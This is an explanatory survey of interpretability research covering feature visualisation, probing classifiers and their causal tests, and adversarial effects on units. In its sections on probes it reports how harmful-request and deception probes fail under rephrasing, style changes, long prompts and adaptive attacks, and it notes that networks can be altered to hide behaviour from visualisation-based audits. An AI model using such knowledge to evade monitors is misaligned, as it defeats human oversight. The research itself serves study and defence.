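Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. On correct answers, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Publications often print only one image per unit, and with a single reference image, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

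Participants did about equally well on hand-picked units and random ones, so the common suspicion that authors print only their best examples didn't matter much here. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, which suggests that the pictures don't need a trained eye, as is also often suspected.

Testing with photographs seems fair when the question is how a network handles ordinary images, although it may give photographs an advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues argue that people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, and that supporters of feature visualisation often claim its freedom from natural images as an advantage. A more serious limit is that the test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's activations. The researchers designed the task to maximise performance, so 82% is closer to a ceiling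 than to a typical figure. The researchers were also often surprised that participants answered correctly, and could not say how they had done it.

The photographs may have helped participants more than the synthetic images did because the task didn't require anyone to separate causes from correlates. If whole dog faces and dogs' eyes nearly always occur together, a person can pick the right photograph without knowing which of them the unit responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that does require this knowledge. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the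 copy with the higher activation. If synthetic images isolate causes, they should help more than photographs do on this task.

Fifty people recruited online took part in each condition. The table gives the share of correct choices in this task and in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
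| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 67% |
| Synthetic and photographs together | not tested | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | not tested | 66% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs. Without reference images, people still got 60% right, presumably because a patch over the main object often matters more than a patch over the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible is right 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area. People who saw the visualisations scored only about four points higher than these rules. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers did the task themselves and got 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs.

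People who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less than people who saw photographs did. Their agreement scored 0.14, compared with 0.33 for photographs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So different people seem to interpret the same synthetic images differently.

The patches all had the same size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. A more precise intervention might reveal a benefit. But the main reason for preferring synthetic images to photographs was the claim that optimisation isolates causes, and this experiment did not support that claim.

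Both experiments used one network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended them to a range of vision models and reported that individual units did not become easier to interpret with a larger model, a larger dataset, a different architecture or a different training scheme. The study examined single units, so it doesn't show whether newer models have interpretable directions that mix several units.

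### Do the pictures and the photographs take the same route?

People may fail at these tasks because they misinterpret the pictures, or because the pictures have little to do with how the network processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated the second possibility without human judgements.

They first showed that a unit's visualisation needn't have any connection with its ordinary behaviour. They altered Inception-V1 so that the visualisations of its last layer showed whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa. The altered network still classified photographs almost as accurately as before, scoring 68.7% on ImageNet instead of 69.1%. In a ResNet-50, a different type of network, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical visualisations with no change in accuracy. A similar alteration worked on a network trained to resist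 attacks.

A company could in theory use such a network to hide something from a regulator who relies on feature visualisation, though Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely be plausible. The altered networks matter mainly because they prove that a network's response to synthetic images can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs. The next question is whether this also happens in a network that nobody has tampered with.

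To find out, they examined units in the last layer of an unmodified Inception-V1. Each class has one such unit, so nobody has to guess what it is supposed to detect. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units that photographs of cats activate, such as a unit for paws. They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each. At every layer, they compared the activations for a visualisation with those for photographs of the same class that the network had classified correctly.

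Their measure was rank correlation, which checks whether two images put a layer's activations in the same order from lowest to highest. They then rescaled it at each layer using two reference points:

- A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another.
- A value of 0 means that it resembles them only as much as photographs of different classes resemble one another.

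The values stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

Synthetic images look very different from photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar kind of image would fail this check. They used two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard models, while NINCO contains only classes absent from ImageNet. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the type of image therefore doesn't produce the effect, although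 the researchers can't rule out that visualisations are simply much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The low values in the earliest layers are not very damaging. Those layers respond to edges and colours, where a visualisation of a cat could reasonably differ from a photograph. Two photographs of cats may also have little more in common there than a cat and a pizza, which makes the rescaled values less informative. The researchers left out a few layers where the two reference points were almost equal. Low values in the middle layers are a bigger problem. *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects, so a useful visualisation of a cat ought to activate the units for parts of cats.

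Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The check supports this well for the last layer of this network. The visualisation correctly shows something that can activate the "cat" unit, but it activates the unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. The check doesn't cover visualisations of units in the middle of the network, where nobody knows in advance what a unit should detect. Passing the check also wouldn't prove that a visualisation is reliable.

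### Two units with the same picture

A better search or better constraints would not fully solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect search would leave a gap, because knowing a function's highest and lowest points reveals very little about the rest of it.

Suppose a search has found the images that give a unit f its lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. To predict f(x) for a new image x, we could ignore the pictures and always guess halfway between f_min and f_max, and our error would never exceed (f_max − f_min)/2. By the theorem, no rule for reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that f is a neural network or that it is piecewise linear. For any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule's worst-case error is at least that large.

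Two simple functions show why. Let x run from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for the least activating image, 1 stands for the most activating image, and the values between them are blends of the two. Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1. Unit B climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 by the time x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Both are at their lowest at x = 0 and at their highest at x = 1, so both have the same visualisation. But on the half-and-half blend, A is silent and B is fully active. Whatever someone predicts for that blend, they will be wrong by at least 0.5 about one of the units. (The flat stretches mean that several images tie for highest or lowest, but tilting them very slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the gap.)

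The person can't even tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, since A and B are on opposite sides at the halfway point.

The same thing can happen with a linear unit. Take an image with only two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare

A = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and B = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

A and B both reach their maximum when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum when the colours are swapped. If both pixels are white, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1. The visualisations show which weights are positive and which are negative, but not how large they are. Limiting the image's overall length as a vector, instead of the range of each pixel, would here give a picture proportional to the weights.

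The only complete exceptions to the theorem and its extensions are very simple functions, such as a linear function of a single input. Functions that can change only slowly as the input changes are a partial exception. This property is connected with resistance to adversarial examples, and a later section covers whether adversarially trained networks have better visualisations.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading units are possible, not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. People in the first prediction experiment did much better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a guess about a particular unit can be right without any guarantee. That experiment also used photographs from the two extremes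 of activation, where knowing the maximum and minimum should help most. When both options were altered copies of the same strongly activating photograph, people's advantage over chance was much smaller. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the drop fits the theorem.

Photographs don't escape the theorem either. Two units could share the same ten most activating photographs and behave very differently on the eleventh.

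If simpler functions are easier to understand from their extreme values, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using existing human data on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit, repeatedly changed the image along the gradient to increase the activation, and measured how sharply the gradient's direction turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the beginning were somewhat easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A broader measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability. They treat the result as preliminary.

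### Using the pictures as hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualisation to explore what a unit might detect, but not to confirm it. They recommend always combining these visualisations with other evidence, including photographs from the dataset.

*Feature Visualization* gives an example in which a single picture would have led to the wrong description of a unit. A basic search for an image that strongly activated one unit in GoogLeNet produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and curved edges. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

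Photographs can also show what activates a unit moderately, which a search for the maximum doesn't. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, and a single picture could easily miss one of these. But with photographs it is again hard to tell which features cause the activation and which only appear alongside the cause. Geirhos and colleagues also note that others have found ways to manipulate the most activating photographs. In the experiment with covered patches, combining photographs with feature visualisations didn't improve predictions, which were 67% accurate with either kind of image or both.

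Researchers can check what a unit detects more directly by changing the image and measuring the unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues mention *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article in Distill, among the detailed investigations that build on feature visualisation. Curves suit such work because they are easy to draw. If a visualisation suggests that a unit detects curves facing a certain way, a researcher can draw plain curves at different angles and see whether the activation falls as they turn away from that direction. Straightening the curve or erasing it from a photograph should also reduce the activation. If these predictions hold, they give evidence for a curve detector that doesn't depend on the visualisation. Such tests are much harder to design for a unit that responds to fur, or to cats and cars, because there are many ways to draw a cat, and switching from one drawing to another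 usually changes several things at once.

Newer methods try to improve the pictures, mostly by changing where the constraints come from. VITAL (2025) is still a search with added penalties, according to Zhou and colleagues. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, also from 2025, instead adjust the text prompt of a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image over many small steps. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can only lead to images that words can describe, and a feature inside a vision model may not have a name.

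Their own method gives up looking for a single best image. Let p(x) describe how likely an image is to occur naturally. They draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

With β = 0, this distribution gives ordinary images, and a larger β favours images that activate the feature more. Among distributions with the same average activation, it is the closest to natural images by a standard measure called KL divergence. The method samples from it approximately by running a diffusion model and adjusting the image at each step to raise the activation. The theorem about maxima doesn't apply directly because the method doesn't look for a maximum, but a few sampled images still can't determine how a unit responds to every other image.

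Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared it with DiffExplainer and with MACO, a 2023 form of activation maximisation, after adjusting all three to reach similar activations. Four people rated sets of images for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4, by how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. It also scored highest in ratings from two language models.

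Another of their experiments shows how strongly an added objective can shape a picture. They kept one feature's activation roughly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7, while pulling the images towards a fixed text description with increasing force. The four resulting images looked very different.

The ratings measure whether people found the images clear, not whether the images helped anyone predict an activation. They also compare three ways of generating images only with one another, not with photographs, which did better than synthetic images in the first prediction experiment. Adversarial perturbations are unnatural patterns that matter to the model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on natural images may favour plausible-looking pictures and miss such patterns.

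## What does a successful probe show about a network?

In probing, researchers choose a property, such as "this word is a noun" or "this request is harmful", and test whether they can predict it from a layer's activations. Feature visualisation instead starts from a unit and leaves people to work out what it detects.

For a yes-or-no property, they label each input 1 or 0, record one layer's activations, h, and fit a weight vector w and a number b so that

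p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

comes close to the label. Here σ is the logistic curve. Fitting means minimising the average of −log p over the inputs labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) over those labelled 0. Finally, the researchers count the probe's errors on held-out inputs.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has a separate activation vector for every token. Researchers often probe the last token's vector or average over all the tokens. Many report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

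People draw three conclusions from a probe's good score: the property can be decoded from the activations, the network uses it, and the probe will work on new kinds of input. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that researchers in early studies largely assumed the network used the property. Even the conclusion about decoding requires comparing the score with a baseline.

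### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A large enough classifier can learn to tell dogs from cats using only the pixels of photographs. Similarly, a powerful probe may learn a task that the network has done little to solve. Belinkov also cites studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might count as a verb throughout. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, and a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

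- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The probe with a hidden layer learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. That accuracy was only very slightly higher than the other probe's. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

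Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that such a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity seems to mislead. A method that gets its labels by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions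 whether random labels measure only what the probe contributes, since the activations may already contain what is needed to solve a random task.

Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. Researchers still use it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as the baseline for probes. Researchers can also design the control to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would help it answer correctly. States early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same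 position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

### Does the network use the property?

A network can represent a property that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained some networks on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, and others on tasks that did not. Probes for the property were about equally accurate in both cases.

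One way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property from its activations and see whether its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the part of the activations that lay along the probe's directions. For one direction u of length 1, this replaces the activation vector h with h − (u·h)u. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The model's last step then predicted words from the altered activations. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

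| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, unaltered | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

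Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy in finding a property had almost no relationship with how much deleting that property hurt word prediction. A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, yet deleting that information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Deleting the part of speech hurt it badly, far more than deleting random directions did. The figures for grammatical relations are hard to interpret, because the method removed 738 directions and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive.

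BERT may still use phrase boundaries. The table comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

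The result also depends on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, random deletion did more damage than the original method. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise, and the paper recommends them instead.

Researchers can also test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. If the direction represents a property that the model uses, steering should change the output accordingly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes steering as a stronger causal test than reading the activations alone.

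Several recent probes accurately read information from a network's activations, but steering, which means pushing the activations along a chosen direction, often failed to change the output as intended. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe identified perfectly whether the true answer was yes or no, but small pushes along its direction had no effect in two of the experiment's settings. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could predict when a model was about to make something up, but steering along their directions did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a failure state in a model answering medical exam questions. A probe could identify this state more than 80% of the time, but steering didn't fix it, whether the direction came from the probe or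 from comparing contrasting examples.

A failed push along the probe's own direction is weak evidence that the network ignores the property, however. The reason is the difference between weights and patterns that Haufe and colleagues described. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies it to language models. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let Σ be the covariance of the activations within a class. The best linear probe, under standard assumptions, is

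w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

while the classes themselves differ along Δμ. In the earlier heartbeat example, steering along the weights (1, −1) would raise channel 1 and lower channel 2, but a real change in the brain signal would move only channel 1. Steering along the probe therefore produces a combination that ordinary inputs rarely produce, and the rest of the network may not respond to it as it would to the real signal.

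*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how well they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. So the probe detected some of what the model uses, but also much that it barely uses.

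Sometimes a model's activations contain the right answer, but the model still gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports one setting where a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, 37 times the rate for guessing.

But probes sometimes find information that can change the output. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies tasks where a model has to keep track of which item belongs to which name. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer. Accuracy rose on all eight models, although the researchers didn't give the method the correct answers. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which adjusting the activations with a probe improved a language model's performance on tests of subject-verb agreement.

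Belinkov also points out that researchers have to choose in advance which property to probe for. This limits what a probe can show about whether a network behaves as intended. The pneumonia detector, for example, identified hospitals by a metal token on the scan. A probe might find signs of lung disease in its activations, and removing them might make its predictions worse. Neither result would show that the detector used the token unless researchers thought to look for it.

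### Why probes can fail on new inputs

A probe is a linear classifier that takes activations as input, so small changes in the activations can add up in its score, just as small changes to pixels do in an image classifier's score. A new writing style or a longer prompt also changes the activations, even when nobody intends it to.

If the new style moves every text's score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, and a new threshold restores the probe's accuracy. If it moves some scores more than others, the ranking can get worse too, and then no threshold will fully restore the accuracy.

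The training data may also cause the probe to rely on the wrong cue. Suppose one activation is 1 for harmful content, another is 3 for text phrased as an instruction, and both are otherwise 0. If every harmful training example is an instruction and no harmless one is, the two groups sit at (1, 3) and (0, 0). A standard linear classifier with a penalty on large weights will have weights proportional to the difference, (1, 3). Using (1, 3) as the weights, harmful examples score 10, harmless ones score 0, and the threshold is 5. The probe would then flag a harmless instruction, which is at (0, 3) and scores 9, and miss harmful content that isn't phrased as an instruction, which is at (1, 0) and scores 1. Testing the probe on held-out examples from the same collection wouldn't reveal these mistakes.

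A probe can detect harmful requests accurately in the collection it was trained on and still miss most of them in another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the last token in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests for each probe. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same collections. On two new collections of harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 43.4%. The probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one of them. The probes correctly classified about 79% to 95% of requests in a new harmless collection, so they mostly treated unfamiliar text as harmless. Some of the drop may therefore come from a badly placed threshold. Accuracy at a single threshold can't show whether the probes still scored harmful requests higher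 than harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes relied on. They had GPT-4o replace only the harmful parts of requests, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe still flagged 79% of the altered requests from one collection, but only 2% after GPT-4o rephrased them. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a process in Python, a programming language. The substitutions sometimes produced odd English, which might also confuse a probe, but the large effect of rephrasing suggests that the probe relied on phrasing.

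A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. Near-perfect accuracy on those collections was therefore easy to get, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues. The language models did much better than their probes on the two collections used to test them. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a request was harmful, the models recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful ones.

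### Probes for deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar instructed the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The probes' AUROC on held-out examples was at least 0.998, while a classifier given only the text of the answers stayed close to 0.5. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

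Kumar retrained the probe with examples in four of the styles, and it reached 0.983 on the other four in the largest model. He concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, but the choice of layer looks at least as important in his figures. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained there without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Varied training data raised that score to 0.983, a useful gain but much smaller than a recovery from 0.485.

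It is also unclear whether these probes detect an intention to deceive or only the presence of an instruction to do so. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie, yet the probes gave almost the same AUROC for these as for real lies. Kumar thinks his results favour the second explanation.

Probes may handle a new topic more easily than a new kind of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. The test used only 12 facts per subject, and the probe may have detected a template shared by the answers. In Kumar's largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe. This is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the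 probe mostly ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tests probes on ten deception datasets, argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception.

Probes for other properties have similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes that estimate how well someone writes in a language lost 37.9% of their performance on unfamiliar collections of texts, apparently because they had relied partly on the language and topic. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct got worse when the task changed, especially with long answers. New probes trained on the new task could still do well, because the activations still contained the information but represented it differently.

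The model's own confidence in its answer is an obvious baseline for such probes, and it takes almost no computation to obtain. In *Detection Without Correction*, confidence matched or beat the probes in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe in *Legible Failures* beat confidence by 0.100 on average, even after changes to the vocabulary, the surrounding text and the amount of distracting information.

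### Probes on a deployed model

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. The researchers trained their probes on short prompts and conversations and tested them on very different data, including prompts made mostly of computer code and up to about a million tokens long.

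Their simplest linear probe averages the score over all n tokens:

f = (1/n)(w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)

The probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Averaging scores across tokens is enough to explain such a failure. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

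An alternative is to use the highest value of a running average, so that a short harmful passage can still trigger the probe. But a long harmless prompt has many more chances to trigger it by accident. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest one. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to classify the same prompts.

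| Error | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
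| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| False alarms on long, harmless coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The selected probe handles long prompts well without having been trained on any, but it misses about a quarter of the attacks that develop over a conversation. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

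Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. The selected probe raised a false alarm on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If 100 out of a million such prompts were attacks, it would catch about 91 and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the threshold. On their combined measure, the selected probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.18% for the simple linear probe. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either one alone, although the margins of error were wide.

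## What happens to interpretable units and explanations when an input is perturbed?

Probes can fail when the style or length of a text changes, even if nobody intended them to fail. Researchers have also applied interpretability tools to inputs altered on purpose, either to make a network give the wrong answer or to change the explanation of a correct answer.

A tool's result can change after a tiny perturbation for two reasons. The perturbation may have changed the network's internal state, and the tool correctly shows the new state. In that case, the fault lies in the network, and the tool may help to find it. Or the network may be doing almost the same computation as before, and only the explanation has changed. Then people can't rely on the tool even when the network is right.

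### A bird-head unit that responds without birds

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made ten altered copies of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The attack worked on three networks at once: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Each copy was meant to make the networks predict a different wrong class, chosen from those to which they assigned the lowest probabilities. For every unit, the researchers then compared the 1% of original photographs that activated it most with the 1% of altered copies that activated it most.

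One unit in VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads in ordinary photographs. In altered images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. It didn't respond to altered images that contained real birds.

Other units followed the same pattern. Dong and colleagues scored each unit by how closely related the classes of its top photographs were, so a unit for dogs' faces scored higher than one for yellow things. The higher a unit's score, the less the contents of its top altered images matched its top photographs, and the more the attack's target classes matched them. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units respond to "recurrent discriminative patches", patterns that help the network tell its output classes apart, and don't truly detect objects or their parts.

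The altered images' activations had already moved towards the wrong class by the last convolutional layer, so the mistake did not arise only because the final layers misread units that were still responding to the bird. The researchers compared activations in that layer and found that, on average, an altered image was 1.07 (AlexNet), 1.26 (VGG-16) or 1.34 (ResNet-18) times as far from photographs of its true class as those photographs were from one another. Its distance from photographs of the target class was only 0.73 to 0.80 times the usual distance between the two classes. The odd behaviour of the bird-head unit therefore accurately reflected a change in the network's internal state.

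Dong and colleagues picked out the altered images that activated each unit most, so their examples show that a unit can respond to an image that doesn't contain its concept, but not how often this happens.

### Which units does an attack change?

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used network dissection to match units to concepts in a VGG-16 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They then tested whether the network used these units by setting a unit's output to zero and measuring how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others.

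The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%. Random guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

They then altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active. Units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none. Across 1,000 images and various target classes, the units that changed most were those that mattered most for the original class and the target class.

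Here too, the tool correctly detected a change in the network's internal state. The evidence is stronger because switching units off showed that the network uses the snow unit to recognise ski resorts. Some change in this layer was inevitable, since the layers that produce the label get all their information from it. But the largest changes were in the few units that the network relies on, and most of the important ones had readable names in the ski-resort example. The attack could instead have worked through small changes to hundreds of units that nobody can interpret. How such a faint perturbation can change the snow unit so much remains unexplained.

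The two studies describe much the same behaviour and differ mostly over what "detect" means. Bau and colleagues write that the attack fooled the network's object detectors, while Dong and colleagues say that there were no object detectors to fool. A unit may still be a good detector even if an adversarial input can activate it wrongly, but anyone relying on it should know that this can happen.

### How a unit can match a concept and respond without it

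In photographs, the shapes and textures of a bird's head nearly always appear with a bird, so a unit that responds to them seems to detect bird heads. An attacker can use combinations of pixels that photographs almost never contain. As in a linear classifier, the tiny effects of many pixel changes can add up to more activation than a real bird's head produces, or cancel the activation when a real bird is present.

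The match between a unit and a concept can be loose even on ordinary images. Bau and colleagues measure it as the area where the unit's active region and the concept overlap, divided by the area that either covers. Their unit for airplanes scored 9.0%. This score understates the match because the method always counts the top 1% of positions as active. If airplanes covered only 0.2% of all positions, even a perfect airplane unit could not score above 20%.

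A second test used the unit's peak activation to separate two ImageNet classes of airplane from the other 998. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%. If the unit made mistakes equally often on both groups and all the classes were the same size, it would respond to about 84 other images for every airplane it correctly found. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes, but its activity alone is not enough to conclude that an image contains one.

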